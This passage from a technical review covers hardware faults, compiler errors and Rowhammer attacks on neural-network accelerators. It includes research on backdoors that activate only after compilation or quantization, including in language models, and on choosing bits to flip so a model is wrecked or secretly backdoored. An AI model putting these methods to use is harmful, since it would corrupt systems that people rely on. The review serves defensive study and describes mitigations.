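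Critical errors remained because ECC checks a number only while it is in memory. If a multiplication gives the wrong product, the memory calculates valid check bits for that product and stores it, so ECC does not detect the error. Gnad and colleagues add that GPUs leave some small buffers unprotected, and that a fault in the circuits that schedule the work can corrupt many results at once. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, list two more gaps: unprotected connections between parts of the system, and three or more flips in one word.

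An option with less overhead is to protect only the weights whose corruption would change a decision. Gnad and colleagues calculate that this would cut the critical share from 8.44 to 0.01 per cent for ResNet-18. But the calculation covers only memory errors, so it leaves out the faulty arithmetic that ECC misses.

### Checking the multiplication itself

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a network's arithmetic, and it has a property that helps catch errors: the row and column sums of the product can be worked out without the product. Suppose the accelerator multiplies these two matrices:

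| A | | | B | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | | 7 | 8 |

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which must be the column sums of the product. Likewise, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives the row sums, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The correct product passes both checks:

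| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| **Row 2** | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| **Expected column sum** | 62 | 72 | |

If a neutron flips the bit worth 8 in the number 22, the number becomes 30. Row 1 then adds up to 49 instead of 41, and column 2 to 80 instead of 72. Both sums are 8 too high, so the error must be where the row and column cross, and the program subtracts 8 to recover 22. Unlike ECC, this check works even if the arithmetic unit produced the wrong number.

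On YOLOv1, this checksum method corrected about 60 per cent of silent corruption, and Gnad and colleagues found the network more resistant to critical errors with checksums than with ECC. The overhead can exceed 60 per cent for large networks, mainly because the GPU has to fetch so much additional data from memory. The added arithmetic is small by comparison, since multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and the checksums add only two million, or 0.2 per cent.

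Checksums also protect only part of a network because, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, they do not extend easily to non-linear steps. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to −3 and 5, it gives 0 and 5, which add up to 5, but applied to their sum, it gives 2. The sum of the outputs therefore cannot be determined from the sum of the inputs.

### Clipping implausible values

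Another protection limits the size of an error without detecting it. It suits floating-point hardware, where a flipped exponent bit can produce a value far outside the network's normal range. Gnad and colleagues recorded the largest value that certain layers normally produce, then capped values at ten times that maximum in YOLOv1 and 1.3 times in the vision transformers. A clipped value is still wrong, but the smaller error is less likely to change the network's decision.

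For YOLOv1 on the K40, the share of silent corruption that was critical fell to 14.1 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent in the test with ECC alone. For SwinV2, a vision transformer on the P2000, it fell to 4.8 per cent. Clipping needs only one or two comparisons per value, far less computation than checksums, but it requires first measuring the normal range of values for each network.

EVA2, another vision transformer on the P2000, gave the most striking but least certain result. The share of its silent corruptions that were critical fell from 37.2 per cent without clipping to zero with it. But Gnad and colleagues calculate that the true share with clipping could be as high as 31 per cent, which suggests a very small sample. About ten corruptions, all harmless, would be enough to produce such a limit, because if 31 per cent of corruptions were critical, ten in a row would all be tolerable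 about 2.4 per cent of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.024). Since clipping may have prevented all of EVA2's critical errors or almost none, the case for clipping rests on the other two networks.

Clipping cannot catch a wrong value that stays within normal bounds. Meta (2025) describes hardware faults in its data centres that produce such values during training. The other machines accept them as correct, and training appears to progress without improving the model.

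### An embedded accelerator in the beam

Google's Coral Edge TPU is much closer than these GPUs to the hardware in a camera or drone. It uses at most two watts, calculates with 8-bit integers and has no ECC on its input buffers. In *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022) exposed Coral devices at ChipIR for 241 hours, equivalent to about 30 million years at sea level. The host, a Raspberry Pi computer, was well outside the beam on a two-metre cable, so any errors had to come from the accelerator.

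Most of the errors were small. When the device ran single convolutions, the sliding multiplications that dominate image networks, 91 per cent of the corruptions changed a value by exactly one (from 80 to 81, for example). Scaling the sums back to eight bits probably accounts for much of this. Usually only one number in the output was wrong, whereas errors on GPUs tend to spread to several.

Silent corruptions rarely changed the decisions of complete networks. For the image classifiers Inception v4 and ResNet-50, 0.06 and 0.11 per cent of them were critical. The share was 8 per cent for the larger ResNet-200 on the K40 without ECC, but the networks and chips differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the number format alone. MobileDet, an object detector, had the highest share on the Coral, at 4.73 per cent. A detector has to give the right positions as well as the right classes, while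 a classifier's decision stays the same as long as the same class scores highest.

Estimating risk requires combining these shares with natural rates. ResNet-50 had a cross section of about 19 × 10⁻⁹ cm², which the formula above converts to about 250 FIT (Rech Junior and colleagues give 270). At that rate, one device running continuously at sea level would produce a silent corruption about every 460 years and a critical one about every 420,000 years. MobileDet had a cross section of about 55 × 10⁻⁹ cm², or 715 FIT, of which about 34 FIT would be critical. That is one wrong detection per device about every 3,400 years, or one about every 30 hours across a million such devices in constant use.

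The estimates leave out slow neutrons, which can flip bits if the chip contains boron-10, an isotope that absorbs them and splits into charged fragments. Manufacturers normally keep the amount of boron-10 secret, and the number of slow neutrons depends on the surroundings. Rech Junior and colleagues tested two networks with both slow and fast neutrons, and the cross section was about 25 times smaller on average for slow neutrons.

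In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six vision transformers for 266 hours. By their conversion rate, this equals 258 billion hours of natural exposure, or about 29 million years, though they report it as 258 billion years. The larger of two standard transformers had 5.3 times as much silent corruption as the smaller one, but was more accurate without faults (97 per cent against 93).

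Coelho and colleagues irradiated parts of the network separately to find the most vulnerable ones, saved the wrong outputs and fed them into the complete network. The transformer layers, which do most of the calculation, had the most errors, but these seldom changed the classification. Errors in the first step, which turns the image into patches, were critical in about 15 per cent of cases for the smaller network and 20 per cent for the larger. This step takes little arithmetic, so running it twice would add almost nothing to the workload.

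Other embedded chips also tolerate most errors. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) found that 96.12 per cent of silent corruptions on GAP8, a low-power processor, were tolerable. In *Evaluating the Effect of 14 MeV Neutrons on Google Coral EdgeAI* (Gabrisch, Steffens and colleagues, 2024), soft errors on the Coral caused no misclassifications. Gabrisch and colleagues also observed rarer hardware errors that could disable the device completely, and the network's tolerance of errors would not prevent these failures.

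### Defective chips in data centres

A neutron causes a transient error, but a defective or worn-out chip may produce errors for months. The best evidence on these lasting faults comes from data centres, where operators can compare thousands of accelerators. Meta reports that silent corruption now occurs in about one in a thousand devices, mostly because of manufacturing defects, whereas soft errors had fallen to one per million. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so neither can be converted to FIT.

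Training runs for large language models provide error rates per GPU-hour in ordinary operation, without a neutron beam. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* presents AEGIS, a detection system that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 1.9 million, while slowing the work by 0.86 per cent. The two rates are reasonably close, considering that they come from different fleets and detection methods.

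Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model in the same way, so any difference came from the defect. The errors came in bursts, and one machine ran for 450 training steps before its first error in that experiment. At worst, the errors changed the gradient, the correction that training applies to the weights, by 5.1 per cent. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked normal while the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine.

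Most of these models were as good as the healthy ones. But when Ma and colleagues adapted an existing language model to answer questions, one defective machine caused a sudden jump in the loss near the end of training, and the finished model answered none of the test questions in that set correctly. Training recovered from similar jumps on two other machines because the jumps happened earlier.

The protections that work against neutrons were less effective here. Checksums on matrix multiplication did not reliably detect the errors, which suggests to Altenbernd and colleagues that the faults lay outside the multiplication units. Ma and colleagues suggest repeating part of the work on a spare machine and comparing the results. Altenbernd and colleagues instead watch for abnormal changes to the weights and repeat the last training step when they find one, which limited the damage in models of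 up to 1.3 billion parameters. However, they simulated intermittent faults. A permanent defect could produce the same error again, so the repeated step would have to run on different hardware.

Embedded devices seldom have that option. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and runs shorter tests alongside normal work, but a camera usually has one accelerator and nothing to compare it with. The manufacturer could have the camera classify a stored image with a known answer at each startup. That would catch defects that always appear, but Meta finds that many appear only with certain data, voltages or temperatures. A camera that passes the test when cold may still fail after it warms up.

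## Compiler and number-format errors

Compiler errors are unintended threats from software. They can affect every device that runs the compiled model, and replacing the hardware does not help. They are hard to spot because every compiler changes a network's numbers slightly, and nearly all of these changes are harmless.

### From a trained model to accelerator code

Quantization usually makes the largest change. It stores each number as an integer multiplied by a scale. Many tools choose the scale for a layer's outputs by running sample images through the network and recording the largest value. If that value is 6.35, the scale for signed 8-bit integers is 6.35 / 127 = 0.05, and outputs of 1.1 and 1.2 become 22 and 24. If one unusual image produces a value of 63.5, the scale rises to 0.5. Both outputs then become 2, so later layers receive the same value for both.

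Tools differ in how they treat such outliers. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, compared two tools that converted the image-processing part of DETR, an object detector, to eight bits. One lowered the detector's score by 36.9 per cent, while the other converted slightly more of the network without lowering the score. Shin attributes the difference to how each tool picks its scales. The two tests used different numbers of images, but that would normally change the score by only a few per cent.

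The compiler also fuses operations, merging several into one so that the accelerator does not have to write intermediate results to memory. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show a compiler turning

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

into 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal on paper. But floating-point hardware rounds after each operation, and the shorter formula has fewer operations, so the last digits can differ.

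Long sums cause the same problem. An accelerator splits a sum among many circuits and combines the partial results. Scheduling, which decides what each circuit does and when, groups the terms to suit the chip. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, added 10,000 copies of 0.01² on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905.

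Differences like these can change a network's decision. Suppose that an accelerator keeps three significant digits, that the score for "cat" is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100, and that the score for "dog" is 0.5:

| Order of addition | Steps | Cat | Dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100; the same again; 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Dog |
| Large terms first | 100 − 100 = 0; 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Cat |

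A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so in practice the order of operations can change which of two scores is higher only if they are almost equal. The 16-bit formats keep two or three digits, which makes such reversals more likely.

Integer sums are exact in any order, as long as the register is wide enough. An 8-bit accelerator therefore avoids this problem until it scales the sum back to eight bits. Designs round differently at that step, so one may round 2.5 to 2 and another to 3.

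### The same model on different devices

Early measurements on phones suggested that the processor had little effect on a network's classifications. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) had five phones photograph the same pictures on a screen, then classified all the photos with one network. Accuracy was similar for every phone, at 59 to 64 per cent, but for 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures the network classified one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly. Most of the disagreement came from the cameras' image processing and from compression. In a separate test, five phones classified identical files and disagreed on only 0.64 per cent of them. These disagreements came from the way two of the phones decoded JPEG files, and they disappeared with PNG files.

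Newer work finds more disagreement in quantized models. Shin ran the same ResNet-50 on several embedded and desktop processors, with the same scales, and counted the images out of 1,000 on which two processors gave the same answer:

| Processors compared | Same integer routines? | Agreement, 32-bit model | Agreement, 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
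| i.MX8M-Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | No | 1,000 | 965 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 958 |

The 8-bit model gave identical answers only where both processors used the same routines for integer arithmetic. Shin also tried making every scale a power of two, a remedy that had worked for two routines on a single GPU. With this change, agreement between the Raspberry Pi and the Intel processor fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

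An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal these disagreements. The Jetson's GPU scored 76.2 per cent and its CPU 75.0 per cent, although they disagreed on 39 images, because switching processors corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. The disagreements matter in a car that runs the same network on two different processors so that each can check the other. With an 8-bit model, the two would disagree on about one image in 25 even if neither had a fault. But Shin tested only one unit of each device, so the results do not show whether two copies of the same chip can differ.

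Other studies also suggest that errors come more from number formats than from the chip itself. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), moving text classifiers between devices changed none of 128 labels per model family, while 8-bit quantization on the same GPU changed one in 192. *MLVC* (2026) describes a video codec whose developers expected 8-bit integers to remove differences between devices, but no two GPUs or NPUs gave identical outputs.

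The choice of software can affect accuracy more than any of the factors above. On one embedded board, ResNet-152 was 76.6 per cent accurate with NVIDIA's TensorRT software and 72.0 per cent accurate with ONNX Runtime, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). But converting a model does not always reduce its accuracy. In *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026), following the chip makers' recommended steps improved both speed and accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of chip and task.

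Shin also found that Qualcomm's tools accepted a ResNet-50 that was already in 8-bit form, ignored its scales, and compiled and ran it without an error message. Accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 per cent, whereas Qualcomm's own quantization gave 73.5 per cent. A compiler from the chip maker DEEPX rejected the same kind of model, which is safer because a developer cannot ship a model that does not compile.

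### Three faults in a language-model service

Any accuracy test would have caught the Qualcomm failure, but subtler errors can pass one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had degraded the answers of the company's Claude language models since August. These models ran in data centres on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. They are far larger than an embedded chip could run, but embedded compilers make similar optimisations.

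Users noticed weaker answers, and some saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. Only one of the three faults was a compiler error. A second sent requests to servers meant for longer texts, and affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. The third, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers, produced the stray characters.

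The compiler error affected the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software then picks at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token was sometimes missing from this group. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits because the TPU's circuits natively use 32 bits. As a result, different steps ranked different tokens highest.

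A simplified example shows how a token can disappear. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3014. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, so 0.3014 becomes 154/512, or about 0.3008. If one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high, the second step discards the most likely token, because 0.3008 is less than 0.3014.

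The compiler was working as designed when it produced this mismatch, because a setting that is on by default permits the extra precision. Anthropic added a workaround, then replaced it in August 2025 with what it believed was a proper fix. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most likely tokens quickly by allowing mistakes among the least likely candidates. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the operation returned completely wrong results.

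The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. Engineers released changes to small groups first, but the three overlapping faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

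Anthropic withdrew the faulty code, switched to an exact search for the most likely tokens and moved more of the arithmetic to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and decided to check quality continuously on the live service. Withdrawing the code from the first affected model took about ten days. Such an error in a camera would remain until someone updated the software, and the owner might never notice it.

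### The same deviations as a weapon

Chen and colleagues asked whether an attacker could exploit an official, unmodified compiler. They first compiled three image classifiers with each of three common compilers. On 100 random images, the outputs changed by less than a millionth and every classification stayed the same.

They then trained models to be sensitive to these tiny changes. An image with a small trigger pattern brings a value inside the network very close to a threshold, and only the compiled model's rounding pushes it over. Once the value crosses the threshold, later layers produce the answer the attacker chose. The attack works only if the victim downloads the model, tests it before compilation and then compiles it with software the attacker anticipated. Unlike a hardware Trojan, it does not alter the chip.

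Chen and colleagues tested six models. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 96.6 to 100 per cent of cases, while at least 99.9 per cent of ordinary images kept their classification. One version of the attack worked on 99.8 per cent of images with the intended compiler and hardware but only at chance level with five other combinations, so testing the model with a different compiler would have missed the backdoor.

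Chen and colleagues also searched for natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They looked for images for which a model's two highest scores were nearly tied, and kept those whose classification changed when the model was compiled. They then replaced unimportant pixels with random values for as long as the classification still changed at least 80 per cent of the time. They found natural triggers for 31 of the models.

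The practical risk is smaller than that figure suggests. The triggers were large and took a deliberate search to find, and they switched the answer only between two nearly tied classes. An attacker able to run such a search could probably fool the model more easily with a crafted input. Still, the result shows that popular models contain the weakness even when no one has planted it. A rounding difference that decides a near-tie by chance is an unintended threat, but it becomes part of an attack if someone has shaped the weights to exploit it.

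Later work extends the idea beyond image models and compilers. Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that a chosen image, with no trigger pattern, received different labels on different GPUs. They succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time, except with one pair of GPUs that gave identical results for one of the networks. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors planted in language models that stayed mostly dormant in ordinary tests. The backdoors worked in 85.1 per cent of cases on average after compilation and in 95.4 per cent after 8-bit quantization, which changes the numbers more than compilation does. This is a particular concern for embedded devices, which rely heavily on quantization.

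### Testing the version that ships

The main defence against compiler errors is differential testing, which means running the same input through two versions of a model and comparing the outputs. One version, usually the original model on a well-tested platform, serves as the reference. The test has to allow for normal rounding. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, accept an output a for a reference value b if

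|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|

For a reference value of 20, the limit is 0.0025, so 20.002 passes and 20.003 fails.

Wen and colleagues assembled 100,000 artificial models from parts of real ones and ran them on five accelerators. Among the models that ran on all five, outputs differed from those on NVIDIA's accelerator by more than the limit for 0.2 per cent on AMD's, 0.4 per cent on Intel's, 5.1 per cent on Huawei's and 14.1 per cent on a Mac. Some of the causes were mistakes in the software. On the Mac, for instance, a function that adds extra values around the edge of the data could overwrite the data itself if it had to add too many. These rates come from random combinations of operations on data-centre and desktop machines, and established networks probably do better because so many people have already run them.

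A mismatch does not show which version is wrong. To locate the cause, Wen and colleagues compare the two versions step by step until they find the first operation whose outputs differ. Because compilers may reuse results from earlier runs, *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compares three versions: an uncompiled model, a freshly compiled one and a compiled one that has already handled other inputs. Six of the 42 confirmed bugs reported in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) appeared as inconsistent results, which can be silently wrong, so looking only for crashes is not enough.

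Developers also need to test the compiled model on the intended chip and with the compiler version they will ship. Shin's results suggest comparing answers image by image as well as comparing overall accuracy. The test also needs enough images to catch rare errors. If an error affects one input in 1,000, a test with 100 random images misses it about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), while a test with 3,000 misses it about 5 per cent of the time.

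Testing with more images does not help against a planted backdoor, because the tester does not know the trigger. Briefly retraining a downloaded model on trusted data before compiling it may help, since this shifts the attacker's finely tuned weights. In tests by Wang and colleagues, retraining cut the attack's success rate to at most 2 per cent. Möller and colleagues cut it to at most 6 per cent with a single training step. Retraining was less effective for Chen and colleagues. In two of their models, the trigger still worked 18 and 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent by chance, and natural triggers also survived retraining.

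Once a device is in use, it can check itself for software errors with canary inputs, like the stored image that can reveal a defective chip. (Anthropic also uses "canary" for a small first release of new software.) Clear, ordinary images can catch gross failures such as the ignored scales, but near-ties, inputs whose top two classes score almost equally, are more sensitive to small errors. In the device-by-device tests of *Same Text, Different Prediction*, quantization changed labels only for inputs with some of the smallest margins between classes.

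The stored outputs should come from the same compiled model on the same type of chip, since another type may produce different outputs without being faulty. Shin repeated 8-bit runs 30 times and got bit-identical results, so on hardware like this even a tiny difference would justify an alarm. The device should also run its canaries alongside its normal work. A canary that ran alone at startup could easily miss an error like the one in Anthropic's service, which depended on the batch size and on neighbouring operations.

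## Chosen bit flips in stored weights: the Rowhammer attacks

Rowhammer is an intended threat that comes through software. It can damage a clean model while the model is running, whereas a compiler backdoor works only if the victim downloads a tampered model. The attacker's program accesses only its own data, in neighbouring parts of the memory, and never writes to the victim's weights.

### How reading one row disturbs another

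DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows of one or two kilobytes. To read any part of a row, the memory has to activate the whole row, and each activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. Cells also lose charge on their own, so the memory regularly refreshes every row. A bit flips if the rows next to it are activated too many times between two refreshes.

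Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured these limits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 graphics memory. The memory refreshed each row every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 activations. Each activation takes at least about 45 nanoseconds, which leaves time for about 500,000 between refreshes, about 40 times as many as the attack needs.

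Memory makers therefore added a defence called target row refresh, which tracks the most active rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers overwhelm it by accessing many decoy rows. The decoys use up most of the available row activations, so the first attacks on GPUs produced few flips.

Bits in newer memory tend to flip after fewer activations. Lin and colleagues cite thresholds of 139,000 activations for DDR3 (an older type of main memory), 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4 (a low-power type common in phones).

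### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to run a program on a machine whose memory also holds the victim's weights. The program's data and the weights must lie in the same bank, a section of the memory chip with its own rows. The attacker also needs weak cells, which are usually a small minority and flip in a particular direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. To find them, the attacker hammers the program's own memory and notes which bits flip. The program then releases the memory containing a weak cell just before the victim requests memory, so that the weights end up there.

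A bit that would wreck the network is useless to the attacker if no weak cell can flip it. *DeepHammer* (2020) checks each candidate bit against a map of the machine's weak cells and skips any bit without a match in both position and flip direction. Weak cells can be numerous. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports 22,918 on two machines, of which 11,660 flipped from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0.

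The attacker usually has to know the network's weights to tell which bits to flip. Getting the weights is easy if the victim uses a model that anyone can download, and much harder if the developer keeps them secret.

### Finding the critical bits

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss, a measure of the network's error, changes as that weight changes. Training uses gradients to lower the loss, but an attacker can use them to raise it. The attacker can estimate how much a bit flip would raise the loss by multiplying the weight's gradient by the change the flip would make to the weight.

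Take the 8-bit weight +5, stored as 00000101, and suppose that its gradient is −0.01, so that raising the weight by one step lowers the loss by 0.01:

| Bit flipped | New weight | Change in weight | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 (1 to 0) | 4 | −1 | +0.01 |
| Worth 64 (0 to 1) | 69 | +64 | −0.64 |
| Worth −128 (0 to 1) | −123 | −128 | +1.28 |

The attacker would flip the top bit. Flipping the bit worth 64 would also change the weight a lot, but in a direction that should improve the network.

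A gradient gives only a rough estimate of a flip's effect, because it describes small changes and a flip can be a large one. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) therefore combined gradients with trials in *Bit-Flip Attack*. They used gradients to pick the most promising bit in each layer, then flipped each of these bits in turn, measured the loss on a small sample of images and restored the bit. They kept the flip that raised the loss most and repeated the search on the damaged network. One gradient calculation ranks all the bits at once, so they did not have to try 93 million flips separately.

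They ran the search on image classifiers with 8-bit weights, until accuracy fell below 0.2 per cent. Guessing at random among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1 per cent. The number of flips is the median of five trials:

| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Chosen flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
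| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

By contrast, 100 random flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The search required the weights and some sample images but not the training data. Rakin and colleagues changed the bits in a simulation, so the experiment showed which flips would do harm but not whether an attacker could cause them. Galil and colleagues have since needed only two flips to wreck ResNet-50.

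### Random and chosen flips in numbers

Suppose a hypothetical network has 64 million weight bits, and flipping any one of 20 critical bits would wreck it. A random flip has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of hitting a critical bit (20 / 64,000,000). An attacker who knows the critical bits can target them, but can flip one only if it is stored in a suitable weak cell.

The chance of a fit depends on how many weak cells there are. Operating systems commonly hand out memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. Suppose that the attacker can move a page of weights anywhere in memory, and that 5,000 cells that flip in the right direction lie at random positions within their pages. The chance that at least one of them matches a particular critical bit is

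1 − (1 − 1/32,768)^5,000 ≈ 0.14

With 20 critical bits to choose from, the exponent becomes 100,000 and the chance rises to about 95 per cent. With the same 20 bits but only eight weak cells, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. An attacker on a machine with few weak cells therefore needs a network with many critical bits, such as a floating-point network.

### Eight flips on a GPU

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks of an A6000 card for 30 hours each, with error-correcting codes (ECC) off, and found only eight bit flips. They found none on a laptop's RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

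They then tried four of the flips on image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two hit the top exponent bit of whichever weight was stored there. In this format, flipping that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent with one of these flips and to 0.02 per cent with the other. The remaining two flips hit mantissa bits and left accuracy at 80.24 per cent.

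These accuracies are the worst of 50 attempts. In each attempt, the researchers moved the model by a random distance in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. They did not use gradients to choose a weight. Even so, with one of the flips, the most damaging of the first eight attempts cut accuracy by more than 99 per cent, averaged over five networks. The attack was only partly aimed, because the weak cell fixed the bit's position within the weight but the weight was hit at random. The same approach would probably do little to 8-bit weights, which random flips seldom harm. It failed on 32-bit models because none of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit.

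### One flip that plants a backdoor

Two studies from 2025 describe attacks that flip a single bit to plant a backdoor that responds only to a trigger. Such a backdoor is harder to notice than a network that suddenly gets everything wrong.

A simplified example shows how changing one weight can be enough for an attack. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier calculates its score for "speed limit" from many features, one of which is almost always zero in ordinary images. The weight for that feature is 5, and a bit flip raises it to 69. Ordinary images almost always get the same score as before, because the weight is multiplied by zero. The attacker then designs a small sticker that raises the feature to 100. The feature now adds 6,900 to the score instead of 500, which may be enough for "speed limit" to outscore every other class.

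Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, showed that one bit flip can backdoor a full-precision model. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the idea to quantized models, which matter more for embedded devices. Its trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.0 per cent, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. Scanning the model before installation would not detect it either, because the flip happens later, in memory.

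### GPU attacks in 2026

Several attacks published in 2026 target the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. These tables record which parts of memory each program may use, and they are stored in the same DRAM as the weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how flipping a bit in a page table can let a program read and write all of the GPU's memory, again with ECC off. That would remove two of the obstacles described above, because the attacker could read the victim's weights instead of having to know them in advance, and could change any number of them without finding a weak cell for each.

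*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that another of these attacks, GeForge, caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX 6000. The flips were still few enough for ECC to stop the attacks, because ECC corrects any flip that is the only one in its word.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, raised the numbers by spending more of the available activations on the rows next to the target and fewer on decoys. The table compares their method with GPUHammer's on four workstation cards. They hammered four banks on each card for a day per bank, with ECC off:

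| Card | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |

The last column matters because ECC, which protects 16 bytes at a time on these cards, cannot repair a double flip. Most of the double flips seem to occur by chance, because there are so many flips. If n flips land at random among W of these 16-byte words, about n² / 2W words receive two. A bank of the A5000 has about 4.2 million such words, so its average of 23,597 flips should produce about 66 double flips, or 265 in four banks. The actual number was 306. Because n is squared, ten times as many flips give a hundred times as many double flips. GPUHammer produced only a handful of flips per bank,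 so two would almost never have landed in the same word.

Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. In four banks they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. One further error was silent. Three flipped bits in one word produced the same ECC result as a single flip elsewhere in the word, so ECC flipped a fourth, correct bit and reported a successful repair.

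They also used these errors to take control of the host computer with ECC on. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. Even a detected error can be enough, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down.

The experiments measured bit flips and access to memory, not network accuracy. The results suggest that ECC still helps a great deal against an attacker who aims directly at weights. With 94 detected errors for each silent one, such an attacker would mostly crash the GPU, harming availability, and would rarely change an answer unnoticed. The page-table attack is the more serious threat to weights on a card with ECC.

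### How vendors responded

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. It also said that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and the settings (The Hacker News, 2025). However, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent, and it takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory. The cloud provider that rented out the other three cards in the GPUThor tests left ECC off and did not let users enable it.

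Google seems to have initially considered the danger small. It offered the discoverers of GPUBreach a reward of $600, according to heise online, which notes that reports of serious flaws in the Chrome browser sometimes earn $43,000.

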